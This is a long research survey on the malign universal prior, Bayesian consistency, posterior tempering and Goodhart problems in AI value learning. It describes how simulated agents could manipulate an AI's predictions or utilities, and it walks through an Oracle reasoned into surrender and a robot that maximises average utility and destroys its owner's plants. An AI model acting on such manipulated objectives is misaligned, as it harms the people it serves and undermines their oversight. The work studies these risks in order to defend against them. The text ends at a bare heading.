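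In an online exchange with Christiano, a critic objected that a program could save the same bits without any agents, by searching for data that someone is using to make an important decision and then predicting that data honestly. The critic guessed that this would take about 30 bits, compared with 96 for agents who evolve, find a way to control the output and decide to deceive someone, which would give the honest program $2^{66}$ times as much weight. Christiano replied that "an important decision" is hard to define in a few bits, whereas the agents can recognise one without the program having to define it. He also thought that for any pattern the honest program might search for, the agents could deliberately produce a simpler one.

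Another participant in the debate started a similar count expecting the prior to be safe, but concluded that it was malign. By that count, the first person in a universe to use the prior for a crucial decision is in the most danger, because the first user is easy to single out. If everyone used the prior all the time, the agents would need about as many bits to pick out one user as the direct model needs to pick out one person.

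### What it would do to a value learner

For most of the value learner's life, a malign hypothesis would make the same predictions about human feedback as the direct model. To predict whether someone will ask for coffee or tea this morning, for example, the agents can check their simulation of that person and give the right answer. Even a thousand more mornings of correct predictions would not change the odds between the two hypotheses.

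But a value learner also takes utilities from its hypotheses, so agents that control a program's output control the utility it assigns to each outcome. They could match the person's ratings for drinks but assign the highest possible utility to a plan to build a machine that would serve the agents' own ends. Nobody has rated that plan, so the hypothesis would still fit all the ratings.

On the hypothesis, the person might also be a figure in a simulation, with the simulators choosing the ratings the robot sees and their aims being the real objective. This pair of an objective and an observation model fits everything the person does, like the degenerate pairs of Armstrong and Mindermann.

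Errors about objectives are harder to notice than errors in prediction. A hypothesis that predicts the wrong answer loses weight as soon as the person replies. The robot acts on a false utility without such a test, and people can object only afterwards, if the action leaves them able to. The dominance bound doesn't cover false utilities, and even for predictions it allows far more errors than the one the scheming agents might need.

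An agent can get utilities wrong even without scheming. A commenter on *Save the princess*, a discussion of AIXI and utility functions, points out that an agent in a very complex environment must use approximate models, which it selects for how well they predict its sensory inputs rather than how accurately they assign utilities.

Xu discusses an extreme case, Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity could, as a "hail mary", use the universal prior to construct a utility function that will control the entire future. Few decisions would be more worth influencing, so Xu expects the resulting function to represent the values of some simulated universe, perhaps with a fraction of human values mixed in if the civilisations involved strike bargains.

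Xu doubts that agents with different aims would cancel one another out, because a hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length, so the simplest universe may have most of the influence over any given decision. Even if a hundred universes were equally simple, their agents could take turns by each acting with a probability of 1%. Each universe would lose less than 7 bits, which hardly matters if the lead is anything like 390 bits.

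### Could the agents know enough to succeed?

The same critic argued that the agents could never learn how their actions affect the output, because nothing inside a simulated universe reveals what the program writes. For every program that writes a 1 in some situation, another of the same length writes a 0, so the agents cannot tell which bit they are sending.

Christiano answered that the agents exist in many programs at once, with the same physics but different reading rules. A program whose rule reverses their message gets the known data wrong and loses its weight early on. The outcome then depends on whether, among the programs that reproduce the data, more weight belongs to rules that pick up a deliberate message or to rules that happen to read one particular keyboard. The agents could write their message in many places that are easy to specify, while whoever built the keyboard wasn't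 thinking about reading rules. This seems a good answer to the narrow point about reversed bits, but it still assumes that agents would devote resources to a project whose results they could never see.

Timing is another difficulty, because the simplest rules start reading at the first moment of a universe, long before any life exists there. But Xu points out that the direct model also has to skip billions of years before the person starts typing, and that some very large numbers have short descriptions.

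In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a more basic objection. No program can compute the universal prior, so agents inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it, only people who use some computable approximation. The agents can influence the exact prior, but they can't work out what it will be used for. They may have no influence over the approximations, which they can study. And since approximations need not converge, as Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, what the agents learn from one might not hold for another.

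Self-reference makes this worse. If an approximation runs the agents' own program, their simulation of its user contains a slower copy of themselves, which contains an even slower copy. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the user reads their output, that moment may have already passed for the agents, so they can no longer change what they wrote.

Some replies describe how the agents might manage without an exact simulation. They could simulate a world up to the moment just before someone first uses the prior, which doesn't require computing the prior. To follow events after that, they could simulate what happens after each possible answer. This adds one bit of complexity for every bit of the answer, but the same is true of any other program, since the answers are effectively random to all of them.

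The agents might also manage with rough reasoning. One commenter compares them to an expert competing with nine others to advise a government. The expert can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without building a second government to find out. nostalgebraist replies that small errors can completely change the outcome in a system that refers to itself, just as a thin layer of air around a wing determines the wing's behavior. The commenter counters with a chess program that plays well even though it assumes, several moves ahead, that its opponent moves at random. These analogies don't settle the matter, and nobody in the exchange had a mathematical model of agents sending a message through the prior.

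### A predictor that doesn't expect to be a computer

Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on AIXI with general utility functions, was at first sceptical of Christiano's argument. He thought that if the universal prior is a sound way to reason, and an agent using it concludes that it might be in a simulation, then people should take the possibility seriously too, and nobody has been deceived. He partly gives up this view in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), on the grounds that an agent using the universal prior does not expect to be "running on a computer".

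People know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, but the universal prior doesn't include this assumption. Under that prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust as from a robot on an inhabited planet. The direct model therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data comes from the robot. Agents who care only about influencing decision-makers would never send data from inside a star, so a malign hypothesis doesn't need most of those extra bits.

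The example in the table shows how much this could matter. Suppose the robot could assume that its data come from a computer built to make predictions, and that the observable universe contains about a million of these. Picking out the right one would take 20 bits instead of 327. Reading its data might take 50 bits instead of 173, since they would already be digital. The direct model would then take 470 bits, 40 fewer than the malign hypothesis under the first guess. The odds would go from $10^{117}$ to 1 against the direct model to about a trillion to 1 in its favour.

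Wyeth still has many reservations about the argument. The agents' universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly, because a very late date may take many bits to specify. That life must care a great deal about other universes and have a lot of computing power, and it may have to coordinate with rivals who have the same idea. He compares the argument to saying that you are a thinking being and not a rock, so a thinking being must have made you, and you had better do what it wants. He thinks this reasoning carries more weight under the universal prior than it would with people, but he guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

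He also argues that the danger should fade. Agents can intervene only at moments that are easy to describe, and these become rarer over time because there are few short descriptions. Each such moment that passes without an intervention counts against the hypothesis. But the danger fades very slowly, and the agents' influence could last for many years, especially around important events. The decline therefore does little to protect a value learner whose most important decisions come early.

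In a review published with Xu's post, the reviewer argues that the problem isn't limited to the universal prior and can affect any AI that favours simple explanations, is clever enough to work out what kinds of civilisation might simulate it, and has hypotheses that refer directly to its own actions and observations. The reviewer calls this last property "cartesian". A good defence probably has to remove that property, because a useful AI needs to favour simple explanations, and relying on the AI not being clever enough would be dangerous.

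*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* is an attempt to construct such an alternative. It gives another example of what goes wrong when hypotheses are about observations. If someone throws a towel over the camera of an agent like AIXI, the agent becomes very unsure what will happen next, even though the towel doesn't change the laws of physics. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, whose hypotheses are whole universes with the agent inside, predict their own actions as well as their observations. But each hypothesis has to reproduce one agent's stream of actions and observations. Locating that stream presumably still takes bits, so the malign hypothesis may keep some of its advantage.

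Designers could instead try to exclude hypotheses in which someone is simulating the AI. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* raises the idea of such an "atheist prior" but warns that it might be very difficult to build in practice. It would need a precise rule for telling these hypotheses from the rest. A reader of Xu's post suggested that the AI should act only on plans that look good under all its hypotheses about what it is supposed to do, and otherwise stop and ask. The reviewer answered that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never do anything, and that if it ignored small conflicts, the malign hypotheses would prevail because they would have astronomically more weight than the true one.

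Xu suggests making the choice of reference machine depend on precise details of history. The agents would then have to simulate that history exactly to know which version of the prior they were trying to influence. This assumes that exact simulation takes them a lot of computation, and that the many civilisations that might want to influence the prior can't share the work.

### The argument without program length

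Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, claims that the argument doesn't depend on the universal prior. In his story, people ask a superintelligent "Oracle" whether their president will approve, ten years later, of going to war with a neighbouring alien civilisation or of giving in to its demands. War is the better choice by any ordinary calculation. But the Oracle reasons that simulating such a moment takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulations for every real instance, and it is probably in a simulation.

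The Oracle then asks why anyone would run these simulations. A plausible reason is to influence real Oracles that reason this way. The Oracle concludes that the aliens' values are more common than human values among possible simulators, so the simulators will show it an approving president if it recommends giving in and a disapproving one if it recommends war. It predicts that giving in will lead to approval, and the real people give up their territory.

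Here the agents' advantage comes from the number of simulations, not program length. Under a universal prior, numbers help much less. A program needs about 40 extra bits to pick out one of a trillion simulations, so the trillion together get roughly the weight that a single simulation would have had. Matolcsi thinks the version with program lengths may be more accurate in an infinite universe, where there are infinitely many simulations, so they can't simply be counted. But he thinks it has led to distracting debates about what simulated agents can compute, even though the simulators could live in a universe like ours.

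He thinks people's main mistake was asking the Oracle for a probability when they needed an expected value. Suppose there are a million simulations for each real decision, but the real decision affects a trillion times as many resources as any one simulated decision. The real decision then matters a million times more than all the simulated ones together, so people should choose as if their decision were real, even though it probably isn't.

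That is a good answer for an agent that already knows what it values. A value learner can't use it so easily, because judging how much each case matters requires the utility function it is still trying to learn. If the simulators' aims are the true objective under the malign hypothesis, then the simulated case is also the important one under that hypothesis.

### Penalising slow programs

Simulating a universe until it produces a scientific civilisation takes an enormous amount of computation. A speed prior, an idea that goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, counts this against a program. In the form Xu describes, a program of $\ell$ bits that runs for $t$ steps has a weight of about

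$$2^{-(\ell+\log_2 t)}=\frac{2^{-\ell}}{t}$$

so each doubling of the running time costs one bit.

This penalty is smaller than it looks. Suppose the direct model in the table takes $10^{120}$ steps to simulate our universe, which adds 399 bits and brings its total to 1,299. The malign hypothesis needs more time, because its agents have to evolve before they simulate our universe. If that takes $10^{150}$ steps, it adds 498 bits and brings the malign hypothesis to 1,008 under the first guess, which is still 291 bits shorter than the direct model. The malign hypothesis would lose its lead only if it needed more than about $10^{237}$ steps. A fast program that predicts the person from past behaviour, without simulating a universe, would avoid most of the time penalty. But if that program were a million bits long, it would have far less weight than either of the other two hypotheses.

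A fixed time limit is more effective. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes considering only programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain time. The resulting predictor keeps a version of the dominance bound that covers only those programs. No program within a realistic limit could simulate a universe for billions of years, so the limit would exclude Christiano's agents. Another commenter points out that it would also exclude the true laws of physics, because our universe takes too long to simulate. The remaining programs work for reasons nobody has checked. One of them might be an efficient learner with its own goals, and the bound would allow it to predict well for a long time and then deviate once.

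Xu reports a similar worry from Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, that even a very fast program can contain slower ones. The fastest way to solve a classification problem might be to search for a neural network and then use it. Searching for the fastest possible network could take more time than that network would save, so the quickest method overall may use a network that does some unnecessary computation, which could serve some other purpose.

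nostalgebraist draws a more reassuring conclusion from the need for speed. People who want useful answers will choose methods that favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate whole galaxies before it can predict anything is about as slow as a program can be. The agents would then have influence over a prior that nobody uses and almost none over the methods that people do use. This is the strongest reason to think that Christiano's argument, in its original form, doesn't reach any system that people could build.

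A bounded system could still be vulnerable if it thought about simulators without simulating them, as Matolcsi's Oracle does. It would have to become confident that simulators exist, work out what they want, and predict how they would respond to its choices. Critics doubt that even a superintelligent system could do this by abstract reasoning alone. Kosoy thinks the risk depends on how much the AI knows about which civilisations might run such simulations, so a safe system could become less safe as it learned more.

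## Does a very flexible posterior converge, and does tempering help when it does not?

An agent can fail to learn the right objective because it has so many hypotheses to choose from, even if none of them contains a scheming agent. A prior is consistent for a particular truth if, as data accumulate, the posterior puts nearly all its weight on any range around that truth, however narrow. This is easy to achieve for a coin. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, note that a Bayesian will learn the true chance of heads if the prior gives some weight to every interval around it. For larger sets of hypotheses, it matters whether the set contains the truth exactly, only comes close to it, or lacks it.

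### Sets that contain the truth

The set of all programs is countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a prior can give every program a positive weight. Joseph Doob proved in the 1940s that a posterior converges to the truth unless the truth belongs to a set with a prior probability of zero. No hypothesis belongs to such a set if each has a positive weight. An agent whose prior includes the true feedback process will therefore converge on it, at least if the data are independent draws from one source and no other hypothesis makes the same predictions.

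The person who picks the left option 80% of the time shows why. Suppose the truth (80%) competes with hypothesis A (60%). Each left choice multiplies the odds of A against the truth by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and each right choice multiplies them by 0.4/0.2 = 2. The average multiplier is

$$0.8\times0.75+0.2\times2=1$$

When one of the two competitors is true, this average is never above 1, whatever the rival. So the odds of a given rival have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever growing a thousandfold. In a typical run the odds shrink quickly, because most choices are left choices.

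### Sets that only come close

Many sets of hypotheses are uncountable. If a utility function can have any real number as a coefficient, for example, no prior can give every function a positive weight. Designers can instead require "full support", meaning that every neighbourhood of every hypothesis has positive weight. Full support is enough for the posterior to converge in smooth models with finitely many coefficients, but not in models with infinitely many.

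David Freedman showed this in 1963 with what amounts to a die with infinitely many faces. The true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, so a 1 comes up a quarter of the time and each later number is three quarters as likely as the one before. Freedman constructed a prior that gives weight to every neighbourhood of the truth, but the posterior almost surely converges to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, under which a 1 comes up three quarters of the time.

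A simplified prior shows how this can happen. It puts half its weight on the wrong distribution and divides the rest among truncated copies of the true one. Copy $k$ matches the truth up to the number $k$, apart from a small rescaling, but gives larger numbers probability zero. The copies get arbitrarily close to the truth as $k$ grows, so every neighbourhood of the truth has some prior weight. But copy $k$ is permanently ruled out once a number above $k$ appears in the data.

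After 100 rolls, the largest number is typically about 17, so only copies 17 and above survive. They fit the data better than the wrong distribution by a factor of about 9 per roll, or $10^{95}$ over all 100 rolls. But if copy $k$ started with a weight of $2^{-2^k}$, the survivors started with at most about $10^{-39{,}000}$ of the total weight, so the agent is still almost certain of the wrong distribution. More rolls make this worse, because larger numbers turn up and eliminate the remaining copies that started with the most weight.

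Adding the true distribution to the prior with any positive weight would solve the problem, because the penalty from its prior weight would stay fixed while the evidence for it kept growing. A universal prior gives positive weight to every computable process. Its weights also fall much more slowly than $2^{-2^k}$, since describing copy $k$ takes little more than writing down $k$.

Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's, so the pair gave a more ordinary example. Someone repeatedly measures a quantity with an instrument whose errors are symmetric but otherwise unknown. The statistician uses a Dirichlet prior, a standard broad prior over probability distributions, and centres it on the Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with heavy tails. For some error distributions with three peaks, the estimate does not converge. With a lot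 of data, it is about equally likely to be near a point above the true value or near one the same distance below it. The plain average of the measurements would converge to the true value.

The estimate goes wrong because the method treats the errors almost as if they followed the Cauchy distribution. If every error were about +2 or −2, the best-fitting Cauchy curve would be centred about 1.73 above or below the true value. Diaconis and Freedman conclude that in problems with very many unknowns, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have."

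Broadening a prior can stop it from working. *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) starts with a prior that is consistent for every distribution on the whole numbers, and shows that mixing in a single extra hypothesis can make it inconsistent. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) studies a problem that looks more like preference learning, in which a noisy numerical response depends in an unknown way on a list of yes-or-no features. The prior mixes functions of the first feature, of the first two, of the first three, and so on. If the prior within each group is a standard bell curve, the posterior converges whatever the true function is, but it is usually inconsistent if those priors are flat, even though flat priors may look less restrictive.

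In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that rules out failures like Freedman's. For every $\varepsilon>0$, the prior must give positive weight to hypotheses whose average log-loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth's. The truncated copies don't meet this condition because each gives zero probability to numbers that do occur, which makes its average loss infinite. Schwartz's condition ensures that the posterior gets the probability of any particular event right, but the posterior can still favour very jagged distributions with spikes exactly where the data fell. In 1999, Andrew Barron, Mark Schervish and Larry Wasserman addressed this problem by also limiting the number of very flexible hypotheses or their prior weight.

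### Sets that lack the truth

If the set of hypotheses omits the truth, the posterior usually concentrates on the hypothesis that predicts the data best, as it did on A when the only alternative was indifference. The review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) points out that more data reduce the influence of a poor prior but generally do not correct a wrong model. Even convergence to the best available hypothesis requires stronger conditions than convergence to the truth, and it can fail when the set is large.

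*Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) proved this for a countable set of classifiers, rules that label each example 0 or 1. In one version of the problem, a good classifier is wrong on 20% of examples and infinitely many bad ones are wrong on 30%. The bad classifiers are always right on the easy 40% of examples and guess independently on the hard 60%.

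After 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard, any particular bad classifier has a probability of about $2^{-600}$ of having made no mistakes. There are infinitely many bad classifiers, so one of the first $2^{600}$ or so has probably made none. The prior in the theorem gives classifier number $k$ a weight of roughly $1/k$, so this classifier starts about 600 bits behind the good one. The good classifier has made about 200 mistakes, so it gives the labels a probability of at most about $2^{-722}$. The bad one gives them a probability close to 1, so it now leads by about 122 bits, up to smaller terms, even though it will be wrong on 30% of new examples.

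More data will reveal that this classifier is bad, but by then another bad one will fit the data well by chance. Grünwald and Langford prove that the error rate stays near that of the bad classifiers no matter how much data there is, even when the method averages over the whole posterior. In the worst case they construct, the best classifier has an error rate of 20% and the Bayesian method ends up near 36%. A different learning rule with the same prior does converge to the best error rate, so the data contain enough information to reach it.

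The method fails because it turns classifiers into probabilities by assuming that the best classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every example. That assumption is false here, because all the bad classifiers agree on the easy examples, which makes those examples recognisable. A simplicity prior does not prevent this failure. The rule "report feature number $k$" takes only about $\log_2 k$ bits to write, so its prior weight falls as slowly with $k$ as the theorem requires.

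### An experiment with too many features

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behaviour in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. Their simulated data followed the rule

$$Y=0.1\,(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)+\text{noise}$$

The Bayesian learner considered formulas with up to 50 features, and in another version up to 100. It also assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere, which was true in the control experiment. In the other experiment, a coin flip decided whether each data point was ordinary, with twice the noise variance of the control, or "easy", with every feature and $Y$ exactly zero. The easy points look harmless because they lie exactly on the correct line, and the best formula was still in the learner's set with substantial prior weight.

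In the control experiment, the learner did very well, and raising the limit from 50 features to 100 made almost no difference. With the easy points, it chose formulas with far too many features and was overconfident in its predictions. In the longer 2014 version of the study, Grünwald and van Ommen reported that its squared error was about three times the lowest achievable until it had seen around 100 data points. It eventually recovered, but it needed much more data to do so with 100 possible features than with 50. Extra hypotheses therefore did a lot of harm, but only when the noise model was wrong.

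Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause problems for the learner. They also can't run an experiment with infinitely many features, so they have strong evidence but no proof that the learner would never recover in that case. The effect is weaker but persists when the easy points vary slightly, and they cite later work on several real data sets in which a corrected method clearly did better than standard Bayes.

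They call the cause "hypercompression", which means that a mixture of bad hypotheses can predict better than the best single one. For example, suppose a coin is fair and the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 20% or 80% of the time. Either one alone loses an average of 1.32 bits per flip, but an even mixture predicts 50% and loses only 1 bit. In the regression experiment, the overcomplicated formulas agreed at the easy points and disagreed elsewhere. Their mixture therefore gave narrower predictions at the easy points than elsewhere, which no single formula with constant noise could do.

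A value learner also averages the utilities of the hypotheses in the mixture, and those can be badly wrong while the predictions are excellent.

### Why a value learner is exposed

Once the designers fix an observation model, each utility function $U$ corresponds to a single process for generating feedback, $P(D\mid U)$, so the posterior over utility functions is a posterior over these processes. If the observation model is wrong, there are two possibilities.

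Some utility function may still reproduce the person's behaviour, such as the one in which the coffee drinker was indifferent on dark mornings. The posterior can then converge, but to the wrong objective. If no utility function reproduces the behaviour, the true process is missing from the set, and Grünwald's results apply. The 90% rule in the drinks robot's model resembles the faulty assumption in both studies, because it gives a person the same error rate on every request, whereas real people misjudge complicated contracts far more often than they misread well-lit buttons. A very broad prior then supplies many utility functions that could fit a person's mistakes by chance.

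These results mean that including every computable utility function in the prior doesn't guarantee convergence. They don't prove that an agent with such a prior will fail, since the examples depend on a particular pattern of easy and hard cases. Extending the universal prior to observation models would avoid this problem in theory, but a practical approximation covers only some feedback processes, so the true one may again be missing.

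### Counting the data for less

A common remedy is the tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power $\eta$ below one:

$$P_\eta(U\mid D)\;\propto\;P(U)\,P(D\mid U)^\eta$$

With $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta=0$ the agent never learns anything. With $\eta=0.1$, ten observations count as much as one normally would. In the 80-in-100 example, the evidence for A over indifference falls from 25,000 to 1 to

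$$25{,}000^{0.1}\approx2.8\text{ to }1$$

so the agent is 73% sure of A instead of almost certain.

Tempering can change which classifier the posterior favors, as well as reduce its confidence. In the classifier example, the lucky classifier had an advantage of 722 bits from the data and a handicap of 600 bits from the prior. Raising the likelihood to the power 0.5 halves the advantage to 361 bits and leaves the handicap unchanged, so the good classifier wins by 239 bits. The less lucky bad classifiers also fall behind the good one.

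Stephen Walker and Nils Hjort showed in 2001 that tempering helps even when the set contains the truth. With a power below one, Schwartz's condition on the prior is enough for the stronger kind of consistency, without the extra limits on flexible hypotheses. The average multiplier explains why. With a power of 0.5, hypothesis A's average multiplier against the truth is

$$0.8\times\sqrt{0.75}+0.2\times\sqrt2\approx0.976$$

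which is now below 1. After 1,000 choices, A's expected gain is $0.976^{1000}$, or about 2 in 100 billion. Every rival that differs from the truth by at least a fixed amount shrinks exponentially in this way, so even infinitely many of them have a tiny combined weight. Without tempering, each rival's average can stay at 1 because of rare lucky runs, and with enough rivals one of them may get such a run. In the supplementary material to their 2017 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen note that any power below one will do here, even 0.99.

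If the truth is missing, the power may have to be much smaller. In another of Grünwald and van Ommen's examples, a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the only hypotheses are 20% and 80%. The 80% hypothesis is closer. Each head multiplies the odds of the 20% hypothesis by 1/4 and each tail multiplies them by 4, so the average multiplier is

$$0.6\times\tfrac14+0.4\times4=1.75$$

This is well above 1, and after 50 flips the worse hypothesis is tied or ahead about one time in ten. A power of about 0.29 brings the average down to 1. Grünwald and van Ommen show that if a power keeps the average at or below 1 for every rival of the best hypothesis, the tempered posterior is mathematically the same as an ordinary posterior in a correctly specified model, so the usual convergence theorems apply. With only two hypotheses and equal prior weights, though, tempering changes how far ahead one hypothesis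 is but never which one is ahead.

### Choosing the power from the data

The right power $\eta$ depends on the true process, which the agent doesn't know. Grünwald and van Ommen found that treating $\eta$ as one more unknown and learning it in the usual Bayesian way leads to powers that are too high, because this method gives more weight to whatever predicts well, including the misleading mixtures.

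Their alternative, SafeBayes, tries a range of powers, from 1 down to 1/256 in the main experiment. For each power, it goes through the data in order, computing the tempered posterior from the points so far and scoring it on the next point. The score is the average log-loss of the individual hypotheses, not the log-loss of their combined prediction. SafeBayes then chooses the power with the lowest total loss. For the fair coin, an even mixture of the 20% and 80% hypotheses would score 1.32 bits per flip instead of 1, which is no better than either hypothesis would average alone.

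With the easy points, SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes, and the additional features hardly affected it. It needed about twice as much data as in the control experiment, which is reasonable, since half the points carried almost no information. In the control experiment, it did only slightly worse than standard Bayes.

The theory behind SafeBayes is less complete than the experiments. The main convergence theorem assumes that no hypothesis can beat another by more than a fixed factor on any single observation, and it applies to an average of all the posteriors so far, not to the latest one. The power that SafeBayes chooses also depends on the order of the data, even when that order is arbitrary. For a value learner, SafeBayes may be most useful as a warning. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that a power well below 1 is a sign that the model is wrong and may need changing, and an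 agent could respond by asking people for help.

### Limiting how much the agent can learn

Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson take a different approach in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015). Ordinary Bayesian updating asks how likely each hypothesis was to produce exactly the data the agent saw. Their coarsened posterior asks how likely it was to produce data close to these, which allows for a small mismatch between the model and reality. If the size of the tolerated mismatch follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/a$, in units of average log-loss, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with power

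$$\eta=\frac{a}{a+n}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations. With $a=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, the power is about 0.0099, so the data count as about 99 observations. A million observations would still count as fewer than 100. Earlier methods used a fixed power, under which the agent eventually becomes certain of something. A coarsened posterior never does, because a small error in the model doesn't become less important as data accumulate.

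In the 80-in-100 example, a power of 0.1 corresponds to $a\approx11$, or an expected mismatch of about 0.09. That happens to equal the actual mismatch between the person's 80% and hypothesis A's 60%, but the designers could calculate the actual mismatch only if they already knew the person's true rate.

The limit conflicts with a universal prior, which relies on evidence eventually overcoming any low prior weight. Suppose the agent adds the true hypothesis, that the person picks left 80% of the time, and sets $a=100$. However long the person keeps choosing in the same proportions, the evidence for this hypothesis over A never exceeds about 9,400 to 1. That is enough if it starts with a thousandth of A's prior weight, but not if it starts with a millionth, a gap that standard Bayes would overcome after about 150 choices. A complex utility function's prior weight might be hundreds of bits lower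 than a simpler one's, so designers would need either a much larger $a$ or a prior that already favoured the right kind of function.

### Recent work on tempering

Much recent research studies how to choose the power. Jewson's review lists methods that match the amount of information in the data, calibrate the posterior against resampled data, or aim for intervals that contain the best-fitting value at the stated rate. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula for the power that tends to give wider posteriors and so reduces overconfidence. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) adjusts the power as data come in, for an algorithm that searches for the highest value of an unknown function by repeatedly choosing where to test it. The power typically starts below 1 and rises to 1 if the model is correct. This setting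 is closer than most to a value learner's, because the algorithm chooses its own data.

One proposed way to choose the power is to simulate data from the tempered posterior and pick a power for which the simulated data resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check can't distinguish between powers in the standard linear model with Gaussian noise.

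Tempering can change little in ordinary models with plenty of data. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) reports that a fixed power changes the spread of the posterior in the limit but not its centre. A power of 0.1, for example, makes the variance ten times larger. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a similar result for predictions, which converge to those of the best-fitting hypothesis as long as the power stays within fixed bounds. Tempering can therefore make a bigger difference in a huge set of hypotheses, where it stops hypotheses that fit the data by chance from dominating the posterior, than in a small model whose best hypothesis is still wrong.

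### What tempering costs

A tempered agent learns more slowly. With a power of 0.1, the true hypothesis in the 80-in-100 example would need about 750 choices, instead of 75, to overcome odds of a thousand to one against it. If each answer takes a person a minute, the comparisons needed for a million-bit objective would take 160 years instead of 16. A single power also discounts all feedback equally, so a clear instruction loses as much weight as a careless click. The robot arm was more selective, because it learned less from corrections that fitted its objectives badly.

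Tempering also does not help if the prior gives too little weight to the neighbourhood of the truth. In their supplement, Grünwald and van Ommen make this point about Diaconis and Freedman's examples, where the only remedy is a better prior. With the truncated dice, lowering the power on the likelihood would only increase the wrong distribution's lead.

Tempering can't supply a missing hypothesis. In the 80-in-100 example without the true hypothesis, the tempered agent gives 73% probability to a utility gap of 0.41 and the rest to no gap, so its average estimate is 0.30. The real gap is 1.39, so the estimate is even further from the truth than before tempering, and the agent will still give up the right option to avoid a loss of 1 unit.

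The same would happen to the robot that was sure a paperclip was worth at least 25¢ to Harriet, who valued it at 12¢. A coarsened posterior would keep some weight on prices above 25¢, so the robot's average estimate would be worse than if it had settled on 25¢. But the robot would stay uncertain, so it might still have a reason to ask her before acting.

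## If the true objective is in the prior, is it safe to maximise the average?

Suppose an agent has learned as well as it can. Some of its posterior weight is on the true utility function, so realizability holds. The rest is on functions that fit the feedback equally well or aren't worth the effort of ruling out. The agent then picks the plan with the highest average utility. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski argues that this can still go badly, because the weight on the true function only sets the rate at which the agent trades it off against the others, without guaranteeing it any share of the outcome.

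### Outvoting the true function

The balcony robot shows how this happens. Its owner wants living plants, and the robot gives that objective a weight of 0.4. It gives weights of 0.3 each to two other candidates, a tidy balcony and year-round greenery. The robot can keep the real plants, which drop their leaves in winter, or replace them with plastic ones.

| | Living plants (true), weight 0.4 | Tidy balcony, weight 0.3 | Green all year, weight 0.3 | Average |
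|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the real plants | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| Replace them with plastic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

The robot throws the plants away, even though "living plants" is the most probable of the three functions.

With utilities between 0 and 1, a weight above one half rules out a total loss. Let $w$ be the weight on the true function, and suppose some available plan is worth 1 under it. That plan has an average of at least $w$. The plan the agent chooses has a true utility of $u$ and an average of at most $wu+(1-w)$. It must do at least as well, so

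$$wu+(1-w)\ge w,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad u\ge 2-\frac1w$$

If the true objective has a weight of 0.9, the owner gets at least 0.89, and if it has a weight of 0.6, the owner gets at least a third. There is no guarantee if the weight is one half or less.

Broadening the prior lowers the true function's weight. If the designers add 30 more functions that fit the owner's ratings equally well, each with a quarter of the true function's weight, the true function's weight drops from 0.4 to 0.1. More ratings of the same kind won't restore it. The table shows that a smaller average gain under the other functions is then enough to outweigh a fall from 1 to 0 under the true one.

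| Weight on the true function | Average gain that outweighs losing everything |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 40% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.01 |
| One in a million | 0.000001 |

Under a universal prior, the last row is realistic, since a handicap of 20 bits is enough to bring the weight that low.

### Do the hypotheses agree?

The table shows the worst case, in which all the other functions score higher under the plan. Demski points out that the remaining hypotheses all generalise from the same data, so it is hard to satisfy some of them while completely failing others. If a quarter of the robot's remaining weight were on functions that also score real plants 0.8 higher than plastic ones, 55% of the total weight would favour real plants, and the robot would keep them.

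Demski doubts that this is enough, because the functions agree mainly about plans similar to those people have already rated. Suppose 100 functions have equal weight, and every familiar plan is worth at most 0.7 under each. Each unfamiliar plan is worth either 0 or 1 under each function, with even odds. A typical unfamiliar plan averages 0.5, but the best of a million averages about 0.74, because it is worth 1 under about 74 functions and 0 under the other 26. A weak agent that considers only a few plans would therefore choose a familiar one, while a powerful agent that searches through a million would choose the unfamiliar one.

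In the comments, one reader argued that the true function need not be in the set, as long as some function in the set rules out every plan that the true one rules out. But when the agent maximises the average, no single function can rule out a plan. In the example, 26 functions give the plan their lowest possible score, and the agent still carries it out. The same reader expected the agent to ask people before trying anything so divisive. Demski replied that an agent can't spend unlimited resources on gathering information, so at some point it has to act despite the remaining uncertainty.

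### The case for the average

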